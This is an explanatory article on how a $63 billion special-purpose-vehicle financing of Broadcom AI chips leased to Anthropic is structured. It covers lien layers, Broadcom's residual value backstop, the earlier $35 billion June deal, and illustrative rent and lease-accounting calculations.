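# How the $63 billion financing of Broadcom chips for Anthropic is structured

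## The deal in outline, and the terms needed to read it

On October 26, 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for AI chips and networking equipment. Broadcom, a US semiconductor company, will sell the equipment, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, will use it. A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for this one transaction, borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic, so Anthropic itself borrows none of the $63 billion. The three banks are arranging the layer of debt that has first claim on the equipment and Anthropic's rent, and Blackstone is providing money for the layer behind it. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss if the equipment proves worth less than an agreed amount. The promise covers a sum equal to the first layer of debt.

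### What the companies announced

This outline comes from Broadcom's press release *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), which covers the terms in two short paragraphs. The release includes quotations from executives of Broadcom and the four financial firms, but none from anyone at Anthropic.

The companies call the two layers of debt "first lien" and "second lien" financing. A lien is a creditor's legal claim on particular property. First lien debt, also called senior debt, has the first claim on what the SPV owns and earns, and second lien debt ranks behind it. The banks are "arranging" the first lien debt, which usually means that they organise the loan and then sell much of it to other lenders. Blackstone is the sole provider of the "committed portion" of the second lien debt, so there may also be a portion that nobody has yet promised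 to lend.

The release contains no interest rate, maturity (the date by which the SPV must repay the debt) or schedule for drawing the money. Deliveries should start in calendar 2027, so the SPV will probably draw the money in stages as equipment arrives. The companies also did not disclose who owns the SPV, how long the lease runs, how many chips the money buys or how the $63 billion divides between the two layers. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the first lien debt comes to about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total (*Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, carried by KSL). *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026), published by the South Korean news site iNews24, points out that the conditions under which Broadcom would have to pay are also undisclosed.

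The deal is smaller than the one reported earlier. The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* relayed a Bloomberg report of talks over as much as $100 billion to finance chips for Anthropic and other companies. In that report, the investment firm Apollo was a possible participant alongside Blackstone. The October announcement covers only Anthropic and does not name Apollo. The companies did not say whether more borrowing would follow.

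Broadcom also filed a report dated October 27 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026), the filing lists Item 2.03, which covers new debts and obligations tied to off-balance-sheet arrangements. Broadcom evidently regards its part in the deal as an obligation of its own as well as a very large sale.

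### The parties and their existing ties

Broadcom uses the name XPU for the custom AI chips it develops with customers. One of these is Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). The October release refers to XPUs and never mentions Google or TPUs. But the companies describe the financing as part of a "strategic compute capacity agreement" that Broadcom had already announced, and the agreement that fits this description, from April 2026, concerns TPUs.

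Under the April agreement, Broadcom acts as the intermediary between Google's chips and Anthropic, which uses them to train and run models (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic also gets TPUs through Google's cloud service. It has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It pays only as Google delivers the capacity, but it owes the money whether or not it uses that capacity. Besides TPUs, Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's processors, according to The Decoder's April article *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

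Google and Broadcom also finance Anthropic. Much of the public information about this comes from the IPO registration statement that Anthropic filed on October 26, the day the financing was announced. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) covers the contracts attached to it. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Broadcom agreed, effective March 31, 2026, to take up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic, solely to cover fees on leased chips. Broadcom is therefore Anthropic's supplier and potentially its creditor, and in the October deal it also supports the SPV that leases chips to Anthropic. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Broadcom could lose money in all three roles at once.

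Blackstone, which manages nearly $1.4 trillion, and Apollo agreed in June 2026 to finance an earlier $35 billion purchase of chips for Anthropic.

### The April 2026 agreement and its condition

Broadcom disclosed the agreement behind the October deal on April 6, 2026, in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the form US companies use to tell the SEC about important events between their regular accounts. First, Broadcom had agreed with Google to develop and supply future generations of TPUs, and to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks through as late as 2031. Second, Broadcom, Google and Anthropic had expanded their collaboration so that from 2027 Anthropic would have access, through Broadcom, to about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity built on next-generation TPUs. The industry measures capacity by the electric power the equipment draws, and one gigawatt is roughly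 the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Anthropic (2026) described the same agreement as covering "multiple gigawatts" and attributed it to customer demand. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called it "our most significant compute commitment to date". The 3.5 gigawatts came on top of 1 gigawatt already due in 2026 through Google's cloud service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*.

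Broadcom told the SEC that Anthropic's consumption of the extra capacity "is dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". The filing does not define success, give a revenue threshold or specify who decides. The statement could be only a warning to Broadcom's shareholders that the orders might not all come, or it could reflect a right for Anthropic to take less capacity if its business slows. Broadcom also describes the capacity in the same filing as "committed by Anthropic", which fits the second reading less well but does not rule it out.

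Either way, the condition probably does not affect the rent on equipment that Anthropic has already leased. Lenders would be unlikely to lend tens of billions of dollars against rent that Anthropic could stop paying after a bad year. The financing in the June deal began with Anthropic committing to lease the TPU systems for five years, according to the research group Epoch AI. Most likely, commercial success determines how much more capacity Anthropic leases, and each lease is binding once signed. The October lease is not described in enough detail to confirm this.

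The April filing also mentioned discussions with "certain operational and financial partners" about the deployment. The June and October financings look like the result.

22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, took from Broadcom's conference call in early September that Anthropic's demand would be 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. The 5 gigawatts is not necessarily an increase on the 3.5 gigawatts disclosed in April, because the two figures may measure different things. The April figure was the part of Anthropic's TPU capacity that would come through Broadcom, starting in 2027 with no end date, while the September figure is demand in a single year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written after Anthropic submitted a draft of its listing documents in June, puts the whole agreement with Google and Broadcom at five gigawatts,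 so the 3.5 gigawatts could be Broadcom's share of that total. The 10 gigawatts for 2028 is harder to reconcile with the April figure, and suggests that Broadcom now expects to supply far more than it disclosed then. The October release gives no figure in gigawatts, so the share of this capacity that $63 billion buys is unknown.

### Why Anthropic leases

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it runs on. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and at the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

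The main reason is that the chips cost so much relative to Anthropic's revenue. Rijo's outlet, PPC Land, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and the October financing alone is nearly four times that. But revenue is growing very fast. The Decoder reported that the annualised rate, which is the current pace extended over a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April. Anthropic needs chips now to earn the money to pay for them, and a lease lets it spread the payments over the years the chips are in use.

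Anthropic could instead sell $63 billion of new shares, but that would dilute its existing owners. It could also borrow in its own name, but lenders would then have to rely on a young company that has just disclosed steep losses. Lenders to the SPV get a claim on the equipment and the benefit of Broadcom's support. Epoch AI found that, in the June deal, this support allowed most of the money to be raised at a lower interest rate.

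The equipment and loans are on other companies' balance sheets, but US accounting rules generally require a tenant to record its own liability once a lease of more than a year begins. If Anthropic's growth stalls, it will still owe the rent it agreed to when it expected to be much larger. The company is not committed to renting everything permanently, and Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it also plans to set up its own data centers.

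### Liens, leases and residual value: the example of an aircraft

Airlines have long acquired aircraft in much the same way, and a simplified case with invented numbers shows how the pieces fit.

An airline wants to use a $100 million aircraft without paying for it up front. An SPV borrows $70 million of first lien debt and $30 million of second lien debt, buys the aircraft from the manufacturer and leases it to the airline. Under the lease, the airline pays rent to fly the aircraft for a fixed number of years, while the SPV remains the owner. The SPV passes the rent on to the lenders as interest and gradual repayment of the loans (amortisation). Both loans are secured debt, so the lenders can take the aircraft and sell it if the payments stop. An unsecured lender would have only the borrower's promise to repay, which is worth little from an SPV because it has no other business.

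Suppose that after two years the SPV has paid the first lien debt down to $50 million and still owes the full $30 million on the second lien. The airline then stops paying. The lenders' recovery depends on the aircraft's residual value, which is what it is still worth after that use. Suppose also that the manufacturer has given residual value support for the first lien debt.

| Aircraft sells for | First lien lenders receive (owed $50m) | Second lien lenders receive (owed $30m) | Manufacturer pays |
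|---|---|---|---|
| $90m | $50m | $30m | nothing |
| $60m | $50m | $10m | nothing |
| $35m | $50m | nothing | $15m |

In the first case, $10 million is left over for the SPV's owner. In the last case, the sale brings in $35 million and the manufacturer pays the $15 million shortfall, so the first lien lenders are repaid in full, while the second lien lenders lose everything they were still owed.

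A guarantee is a promise to pay what someone else fails to pay. If the manufacturer had guaranteed the airline's rent, it would have had to pay as soon as the airline missed a payment, whatever the aircraft was worth. Residual value support of the kind in the table is narrower, because the lenders are repaid first from the sale of the aircraft and the manufacturer owes only the shortfall. The shortfall grows as the resale price falls. If the aircraft were worthless, the manufacturer would owe the first lien lenders the entire $50 million, as if it had guaranteed their loan.

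This matters more for chips than for aircraft. An airliner can fly for decades, and many airlines could use it. An AI chip can lose value quickly once a better one comes out, as 황 observes, and a custom chip such as the TPU probably has fewer potential buyers. The resale price could also be lowest just when the lenders need it, because a slump in AI demand that stopped Anthropic from paying would also lower the price of used AI chips.

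The June deal follows the same order as the table. Quartz (2026) reports that if Anthropic stopped paying and the sale of the chips did not raise enough, Broadcom would have to cover the full balance still owed to the senior lenders. For the October deal, Reuters described Broadcom as "effectively providing a significant guarantee" to the first lien lenders. The companies' release describes the support as going "to the SPV", for an amount equivalent to the first lien debt. The two descriptions may mean the same thing in practice, since the first lien lenders would normally be paid first from any money the SPV received, but the release does not make this clear.

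## The $35 billion financing of June 2026 that came first

The June deal has nearly the same structure as the October deal, and many more of its terms are public. Broadcom has disclosed to the SEC the main terms of its support for the lenders. The available figures for the loans' sizes and interest rates come only from news reports.

### The AI XPV Platform

On June 9, 2026, Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone launched the AI XPV Platform, a programme for financing Broadcom's chips and networking equipment for AI developers. According to their joint press release (Apollo, 2026), the aim is to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo and Blackstone's credit and insurance business are the "initial anchor investors", so the companies presumably expect others to join.

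Only the first $35 billion described in the release was funded. Apollo led that transaction in partnership with Blackstone. It pays for more than 1 gigawatt of equipment for Anthropic, to be installed from mid-2026 at sites run by Fluidstack, which supplies data center capacity to AI developers. That is at most $35 billion per gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts at the same price would cost up to $700 billion. The companies promised far less than that, and the 20 gigawatts is best read as an ambition.

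At the June price, the $63 billion in the October deal would buy at least 1.8 gigawatts. This estimate is rough because the October equipment is probably a later generation and may cost more or less per gigawatt. The October release does not mention the platform, so it is unclear whether that deal counts towards the 20 gigawatts.

Epoch AI connects the June equipment to Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. The equipment probably isn't part of the 3.5 gigawatts that Broadcom disclosed in April, since that capacity starts only in 2027.

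Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the SEC for the period ended May 3, states that on June 8 Broadcom arranged for Apollo to "take on" certain agreements to purchase AI racks, which are cabinets of connected chips, and the related leases to a customer. The wording suggests that these contracts already existed and that another company, perhaps Broadcom itself, would otherwise have owned the racks and collected the rent. The filing does not name the seller. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that the SPV pays Google for the hardware. In the October deal, the SPV buys Broadcom's products, so the two deals may have different sellers.

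### The layers and their prices

The SPV's money comes from three classes of notes and from equity, which is the owners' own money. Epoch AI gives the amounts and rates for the notes, and capefearadvisors gives the reported figure for the equity.

| Layer | Amount | Reported interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
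| A2 notes (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | about $0.8 billion | none | No |

The notes total $34.5 billion and the whole financing about $35.3 billion, consistent with the announced $35 billion. The B notes rank behind the A1 and A2 notes, and the equity ranks last. The A1 notes cost the SPV less than the A2 notes unless Treasury yields are above 4.75%. Broadcom supports both, and the reason for the difference in cost is not public.

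According to capefearadvisors, Apollo sponsors the SPV, holds its equity and is also a buyer of its senior notes. The equity is only a little over 2% of the total. If Anthropic defaulted soon after the racks arrived, and the racks sold for 10% less than they cost, the equity holders would lose their entire stake and the B investors would lose more than half of their money. The senior investors would need Broadcom's support only if the racks sold for less than about 85% of their cost, which could plausibly happen with used computer equipment.

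Epoch AI expects the SPV to draw the $34.5 billion from investors in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as racks arrive, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. This protects the lenders because, if Anthropic failed early, the SPV would owe money only on the racks delivered by then, which secure the debt.

Neither Anthropic nor Apollo has published the rent, but the debt allows a rough estimate. If the rent has to repay all the notes over the five-year lease, at an average interest rate of about 6%, Anthropic would owe about $8 billion a year once all the racks were running. That is roughly a sixth of the $47 billion in annualised revenue that Epoch AI reports for May 2026. The rent would be lower if the lenders were relying on a sale of the racks at the end of the lease to repay part of the debt.

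### How much the support is worth to lenders

The B investors, who have no support from Broadcom, receive 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors. On $24 billion of A2 notes, that difference is $660 million a year when the notes are fully drawn.

Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth to the investors, because the A2 notes have that support and are also repaid before the B notes. Senior lenders accept lower rates than junior lenders in almost any deal, so some of the gap would exist without Broadcom.

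That limit holds only if the market would have lent $30 billion on Anthropic's credit at rates similar to those on the B notes, and it may not have. Investors took $4.5 billion of unsupported risk at 8.5%, but finding buyers for seven or eight times as much could have required a considerably higher rate, even for senior debt. The B investors may also benefit indirectly from Broadcom's involvement, because Broadcom has a strong interest in keeping the racks in use and the rent paid. If so, the 8.5% already reflects some help from Broadcom, and a deal without Broadcom would have cost more. The gap is still good evidence that the support lowered the cost of the senior notes, but we can't infer from it how much of the deal would have been possible without that support.

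Broadcom's own notes from January 2026, due in 2031, pay 4.3%, according to the list of exhibits in its filing. The A2 notes pay almost 1.5 points more despite Broadcom's support. Market rates may have moved between January and June, and investors usually want extra interest for debt that is complicated and hard to resell. But the A2 investors also have a weaker claim on Broadcom than its bondholders do, because Broadcom owes the A2 investors money only if Anthropic defaults and the racks fail to cover the debt.

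### What Broadcom promised

Broadcom disclosed its support for the debt in its quarterly report, signed on the same day as the June press release. The release does not mention the support, an omission that The Information, a technology news site, pointed out the following week. In the quarterly report, Broadcom names Apollo but calls Anthropic only "a customer", and it gives the maximum support as $29 billion. According to capefearadvisors, press reports citing people familiar with the terms had put the support at $30 billion to $31 billion.

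Broadcom calls its support a backstop, and it covers Anthropic's lease obligations over five-year terms. Broadcom's exposure rises as racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays rent. It should peak in the second half of 2027, based on Epoch AI's timetable for drawing down the financing. If each batch of racks has its own five-year lease, some exposure would remain until 2032.

The $29 billion is a gross figure. As capefearadvisors explains, US accounting rules require a guarantor to disclose the most it could have to pay before subtracting anything it might recover. Broadcom would lose the full amount only if Anthropic defaulted when the exposure was at its peak and the racks turned out to be worthless. A smaller loss is much more likely, but its size depends on the resale price of used TPU racks, and there is little evidence about that price.

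Broadcom says it would have "various remedies" after a default and names two. The first is to take over the lease. Broadcom would then presumably pay the rent itself and look for another company to use the racks. This would spread the cost over several years and avoid a sale in a bad market, though Broadcom would bear the risk of not finding a new user. The second is to have the racks sold and make up any shortfall on the A1 and A2 notes, up to its maximum.

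The choice matters to the B investors. If Broadcom took over the lease and paid the full rent, the SPV could keep paying interest on every class of notes, including theirs. But a sale at a low price would leave them with nothing. The filing describes the remedies as Broadcom's, which suggests that Broadcom would decide. It would have no obvious reason to put the B investors' interests ahead of its own.

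### An example of the backstop after a sale

Broadcom's filing discusses the backstop in two passages, but neither gives a formula for the payment after a sale. The layers of the financing suggest an approximate one. The A1 and A2 notes make up 85% of the SPV's $35.3 billion. If the rent paid down every layer in proportion, the senior investors would always be owed 85% of the amount outstanding. Broadcom would therefore owe that 85%, minus the sale price of the racks.

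Suppose that $20 billion is outstanding when Anthropic defaults, and that the racks sell for $9 billion:

- The senior investors are owed 85% of $20 billion, or $17 billion.
- They receive the $9 billion from the sale.
- Broadcom pays the remaining $8 billion.

The total loss is $11 billion, of which the B investors and the owners bear the other $3 billion.

Broadcom would owe $5.7 billion instead of $8 billion after the same sale if the SPV used the rent to repay the senior notes first, which is also common. The $20 billion would then still include the original $5.3 billion of B notes and equity, leaving $14.7 billion of senior notes. The order of repayment isn't public, so the $8 billion figure illustrates how the backstop works and could be wrong by a couple of billion dollars.

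The 85% figure fits the published maximum of $29 billion quite well, since that is 84% of the $34.5 billion of notes. But the maximum could instead be slightly below the $30 billion of senior notes because the SPV may never owe the full $30 billion at once. Anthropic will already have paid some rent on the first racks by the time the last ones arrive.

### Whether Broadcom could pay

A claim for $29 billion would exceed the $19.6 billion of cash that Broadcom held on May 3, 2026, and Broadcom already had $66.7 billion of debt. But its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash that quarter, so it could probably meet the claim by borrowing or by saving cash for several quarters. Taking over the lease would give it even more time to pay.

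Broadcom might have to pay under the backstop while its own sales are falling. Semiconductors brought in 68% of its revenue that quarter, and the growth came mainly from AI chips and networking. Anthropic would be most likely to default in a slump that also reduced those sales. The Information compares the backstop to the financing that Nvidia has used to increase its chip sales, and considers it riskier for Broadcom, which has less money to cover losses.

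Broadcom also had a good reason to take the risk. By May 3 it had made binding commitments to buy $128.1 billion of goods and services, mainly inventory, almost all of it in its 2027 and 2028 financial years. It needs customers who can pay for the chips it makes with those supplies. An agreement that costs Broadcom nothing unless a customer defaults is an attractive way to find them, at least while demand for AI is strong. In the same filing, Broadcom warns shareholders that backstops and guarantees could increase its fixed obligations and reduce its financial flexibility.

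### Google's support for the data center leases

The June deal pays for racks but not for the buildings that house them. Epoch AI traced the buildings' financing to five sites, where project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The project companies lease the sites to Fluidstack, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the capacity.

Google supports the rent that Fluidstack owes for the buildings. The terms of this support vary by site, and it covers only part of the investors' possible losses. Anthropic's rent on the racks is separate, and only Broadcom backs it.

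Lake Mariner, a 378-megawatt project developed by TeraWulf, is the best documented of the five. If Fluidstack stopped paying there, Google could pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that would go towards the project's $3.2 billion of debt. Google's obligation for each building begins only when that building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has committed to fund completing the buildings. In return for its support, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

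Lake Mariner's debt pays 7.75%, 2 points more than the A2 notes, even though it has support from Google, one of the richest companies in the world. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support. Delays are less of a risk for lenders who finance racks, because the SPV borrows the money only as the racks arrive.

The building leases also last longer than the rack leases. Fluidstack's initial lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, while Anthropic's rack leases run for five. If Anthropic does not renew, Fluidstack will need another tenant or Google may have to step in.

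A default by Anthropic could trigger Broadcom's and Google's support at once. If Anthropic stopped paying for its racks, it would probably also stop paying Fluidstack, which might then be unable to pay its rent. Broadcom would have to deal with the racks and Google with the buildings. The two companies would have good reason to work together, because the racks would be worth much more running where they are than in a warehouse. Google might be the most natural company to take over both, since it already runs TPUs on a very large scale.

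## Who borrows: the special purpose vehicle and its lease to Anthropic

The SPV takes out the loans in the October deal, not Anthropic or Broadcom. Broadcom's press release describes a "newly formed" SPV with committed financing from Blackstone and the three banks. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), written after Anthropic amended its prospectus in early November, gives the same account. The obligation Broadcom reported to the SEC after the announcement is probably its support for the equipment's value, not a loan.

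Anthropic owes rent to the SPV, and the SPV owes interest and principal to the lenders. Lenders to an SPV usually take a claim on the rent, which would let these lenders collect it directly from Anthropic if the SPV failed. But they could demand only what the lease requires, and the rest of Anthropic's business would not normally secure the loans.

### How the equipment and the money move

The companies have announced the main elements of the deal but little about their timing. The June deal is the best guide to what they haven't disclosed.

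| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic commits to lease equipment | Anthropic's prospectus |
| The lenders commit the money | October announcement |
| Broadcom delivers the equipment, starting in 2027 | October announcement |
| The SPV borrows part of the money as each batch arrives | Inferred from the June deal |
| The SPV pays Broadcom and becomes the owner of the batch | Purchase announced, timing inferred |
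| The lease on that batch begins | Lease announced, timing inferred |
| Anthropic pays rent, probably every quarter | Lease announced, frequency inferred from Anthropic's earlier lease with Broadcom |
| The SPV uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans | Inferred from the June deal |

If the October deal has about 16 drawdowns, as Epoch AI expects for the June deal, each would average about $4 billion. The SPV would owe interest on each drawdown from the day it borrowed the money, or about $22 million a month at 6.6% a year. If Anthropic's rent started only once the racks were installed and working, the SPV would need another source of money for the first interest payments. Borrowers in this position often set aside part of the loan to cover them. The $63 billion could include such a reserve, in which case somewhat less than $63 billion would go to equipment.

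A late data center would be a bigger problem, because racks lose value while they sit unused. Anthropic's approach reduces this risk. Global Data Center Hub reports that the prospectus describes a strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Anthropic calls the combination of leased chips and dedicated buildings Anthropic Direct. If a building were still late, the lease would determine whether Anthropic had to pay for racks it couldn't use, but those terms aren't public.

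### Who owns the SPV

The companies have not named the SPV's owner. The October release lists the law firms advising Blackstone, the banks and Broadcom, but mentions no equity investor. Apollo reportedly holds the equity in the June deal.

Blackstone is the most plausible owner among the companies named, since it is providing the riskier part of the debt. But the release describes it only as a lender, and the owner could equally be an investor that nobody has mentioned. The stake may be small, since equity made up only a little over 2% of the June financing. The same share of $63 billion would be about $1.4 billion.

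Broadcom has strong reasons not to control the SPV. A company must consolidate any business it controls, which means adding that business's assets and debts to its own accounts. Consolidating the SPV could nearly double Broadcom's debt, which stood at $66.7 billion in May. It would also prevent Broadcom from counting deliveries to the SPV as ordinary sales, because a group of companies earns no revenue by selling to itself.

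Under US rules, capefearadvisors explains, a company must consolidate an SPV if it directs the activities that matter most to the SPV's results and also bears its losses or receives its benefits, even if it owns few or no shares. Broadcom's support exposes it to losses, so whether it must consolidate the SPV probably depends on who makes the important decisions, such as what to do with the racks after a default.

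The October SPV is evidently a different company from the June borrower, because the companies describe it as newly formed. This separation protects both sets of lenders, since neither has a claim on the racks the other financed unless the contracts link the two deals.

The new SPV is probably not part of the wider AI XPV Platform, though this is less clear. Broadcom and Blackstone are in both deals, but the October release mentions neither Apollo nor the platform. Companies trying to attract investors to a new programme would normally advertise a $63 billion addition to it.

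*Anthropic SPVs Stack $71 Billion in Chip-Lease Debt in 60 Days* (Park, 2026) cites an August Bloomberg report that Blackstone was leading early talks on a second package of about $36 billion for TPUs in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Those talks may have grown into the October deal, or they may concern a separate financing that the companies have yet to announce.

### Who keeps the equipment

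The SPV owns the equipment during the lease, but what happens afterwards is not public. Anthropic might have an option to buy the racks or extend the lease, or it might return the racks for the SPV to sell or lease to someone else.

The answer matters most if the rent does not repay all of the debt. If the rent does repay it, the SPV's owner is left with used racks and no debt, and would profit from almost any sale. If some debt remains, the lenders need the racks to sell for a decent price or Anthropic to extend the lease. The phrase "residual value support" suggests that the resale price matters to the lenders, but perhaps only after a default, as in the June deal.

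### A lease that probably began with Broadcom

Anthropic appears to have agreed to lease chips from Broadcom well before the SPV existed. Broadcom's agreement to lend to Anthropic, effective March 31, is attached to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26. According to Rijo, the loan agreement refers to quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under a separate equipment lease.

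Broadcom could transfer this lease, or part of it, to the SPV. Apollo did something similar in June, when it took on existing rack purchase agreements and the related leases. The SPV could instead sign a new lease with Anthropic to replace part of the old one. The October release mentions neither option, but a transfer seems more likely because of the June precedent and because the release describes the transaction as part of an agreement Broadcom had already announced.

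If so, the October financing changed who would collect Anthropic's rent, and may have added little to what Anthropic already owed. Adding the $63 billion to Anthropic's lease commitments would probably count the same equipment twice. The change is much larger for Broadcom. As the landlord, it would have paid for the equipment and recovered the cost over five years. By selling to the SPV, it should be paid around the time of delivery.

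The tenant under the Broadcom lease is a subsidiary of Anthropic, while the lending agreement is with Anthropic itself. The SPV's lenders would presumably want Anthropic to guarantee the rent, since a subsidiary may have few assets of its own. Such details are hard to check because Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the price per pod (a group of connected chips).

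### An illustration of the rent

The rent on the October equipment is not public, but it is possible to calculate what would repay the debt. Suppose that:

- the SPV borrows the whole $63 billion on one day;
- Anthropic pays the same amount at the end of each of five years;
- the rent repays all of the debt, with nothing left for the SPV's owner;
- the average interest rate is 6.6%.

The rate is an assumption based on the June deal's pricing. It uses the A2 notes' 5.75% for the $43.5 billion of first lien debt that KSL reported and the B notes' 8.5% for the other $19.5 billion.

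The rent comes to $15.2 billion a year:

| Year | Owed at start | Interest | Principal repaid | Owed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $63.0bn | $4.2bn | $11.0bn | $52.0bn |
| 2 | $52.0bn | $3.4bn | $11.8bn | $40.2bn |
| 3 | $40.2bn | $2.7bn | $12.5bn | $27.6bn |
| 4 | $27.6bn | $1.8bn | $13.4bn | $14.3bn |
| 5 | $14.3bn | $0.9bn | $14.3bn | $0 |

Anthropic would pay $76 billion in total, of which $13 billion is interest. Some rows are off by $0.1 billion because of rounding.

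The interest rate has little effect on the rent, because most of each payment is principal. The annual rent would be $14.9 billion at 5.75% and $16.0 billion at 8.5%. Whether the rent has to repay all of the debt matters more. If the lenders counted on a sale of the racks to repay the last fifth of the debt, $12.6 billion, the rent would fall to $13.0 billion a year.

In practice the rent would rise as batches arrived and fall as their leases ended, so Anthropic might pay the full amount for only three or four years. The illustration also leaves out the costs of electricity and buildings, and any profit for the SPV's owner.

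The rent of $15.2 billion a year is $3.8 billion a quarter. Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina. About half of that went on short-term capacity, which is significantly more expensive than comparable capacity under Anthropic's long contracts. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity as the Anthropic Direct data centers open, so some of the new rent should replace existing costs.

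### The $125.2 billion commitment

Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters article that KSL carried on October 1. Anthropic filed publicly almost four weeks later, so Reuters was probably working from an earlier version of the prospectus. Global Data Center Hub, which analysed the public version, confirms that the Broadcom equipment leases run for five years. It also mentions a separate estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments.

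Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom has disclosed how much of the $125.2 billion relates to the SPV's equipment. The rent in the illustration would be about 61% of that total, or 52% if a sale of the racks repaid the last fifth of the debt. At the same interest rate, $125.2 billion of rent would repay about $104 billion of borrowing, so other financings would have to cover roughly $41 billion of equipment beyond the October deal.

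The June deal could account for most of the remainder. Its rent would be about $40 billion over five years on the estimate given earlier, and adding the $76 billion brings the total to $116 billion, close to the $125.2 billion commitment. If the June leases are part of that commitment, lenders have already financed nearly all of its equipment. But the totals could be close by coincidence, because Reuters connects the commitment with the capacity that starts in 2027, whereas the June racks began arriving in 2026. If the June leases are not part of the commitment, Broadcom probably needs at least one more large financing.

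Rent on the October equipment is unlikely to start before 2027, when deliveries begin. Global Data Center Hub reports that the leases Anthropic had signed by June 30, but that had not yet begun, start between 2026 and 2028. A five-year lease that began in late 2028 would run until late 2033, so Anthropic could still be paying for these chips several hardware generations from now.

Anthropic warned investors that certain payment or performance defaults could make much of what it owes under its leases due at once, according to the Reuters article on KSL. A performance default is a breach of a contract promise other than payment, so Anthropic could trigger the clause even if it paid its rent on time. In the illustration, a default just after the second annual payment would leave three payments outstanding. If all of them fell due, Anthropic would owe $45.6 billion at once instead of $15.2 billion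 over the next year. The same defaults could also restrict its access to Broadcom's loans.

The warning concerns Anthropic's existing lease obligations, and the SPV would inherit the same rights if it took over the lease unchanged. Lenders would be unlikely to accept weaker rights. Broadcom already has some protection of its own, because Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026, in connection with the lending agreement, and may have to add more.

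### Whether the debt is "off Anthropic's balance sheet"

Park wrote in August that SPVs kept Anthropic's hardware "entirely off its corporate balance sheet" and that their debt was "structurally invisible" to stock market investors. The article came out before Anthropic's public prospectus, and about half of the $71 billion in its headline was the second package, which was still under negotiation. Its description of these deals is common but only partly right.

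The SPV's loans are not Anthropic's debt, and they stay out of Anthropic's accounts unless it has to consolidate the SPV. But Anthropic must record the lease once it begins. As capefearadvisors explains, the liability equals the present value of the rent, which is what the future payments are worth today after a deduction for interest. Anthropic also records an asset for its right to use the equipment.

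In the illustration, the present value of five payments of $15.2 billion at 6.6% is $63 billion, the amount the SPV borrowed. Anthropic might have to use a higher interest rate, which would reduce the liability, to $59 billion at 9% for example. In either case, a lease that pays for all of the equipment leaves the tenant with a liability on its balance sheet nearly as large as the loan it avoided. The actual liability would peak below these amounts because Anthropic would have paid some of the rent on early batches before the last ones arrived.

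Investors might count Anthropic's lease liability as debt. US accounting rules separate finance leases, which resemble buying on credit, from operating leases, which resemble ordinary renting. Both create a liability, but investors usually count only finance leases as debt. A lease is generally a finance lease if it covers most of the equipment's useful life or if the rent adds up to nearly all of the equipment's value. Technology companies commonly spread the cost of servers over five or six years, so a five-year lease of new chips would probably be a finance lease.

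The claim is accurate for the October equipment until deliveries start. No lease has begun, so Anthropic has no liability to record yet, but it must disclose significant leases that it has signed but not begun. Such leases totaled $321.4 billion at the end of June, up from about $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub. The Broadcom leases are probably a large part of that total, which appears in the prospectus but not on the balance sheet.

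Anthropic's use of the racks would not by itself require it to consolidate the SPV. The case for consolidation would be stronger if Anthropic could also decide what happens to the racks after the lease and keep any gain, for example through an option to buy them cheaply. If it did consolidate, Anthropic would report the SPV's racks and loans in place of the lease, and the total it owed would be about the same.

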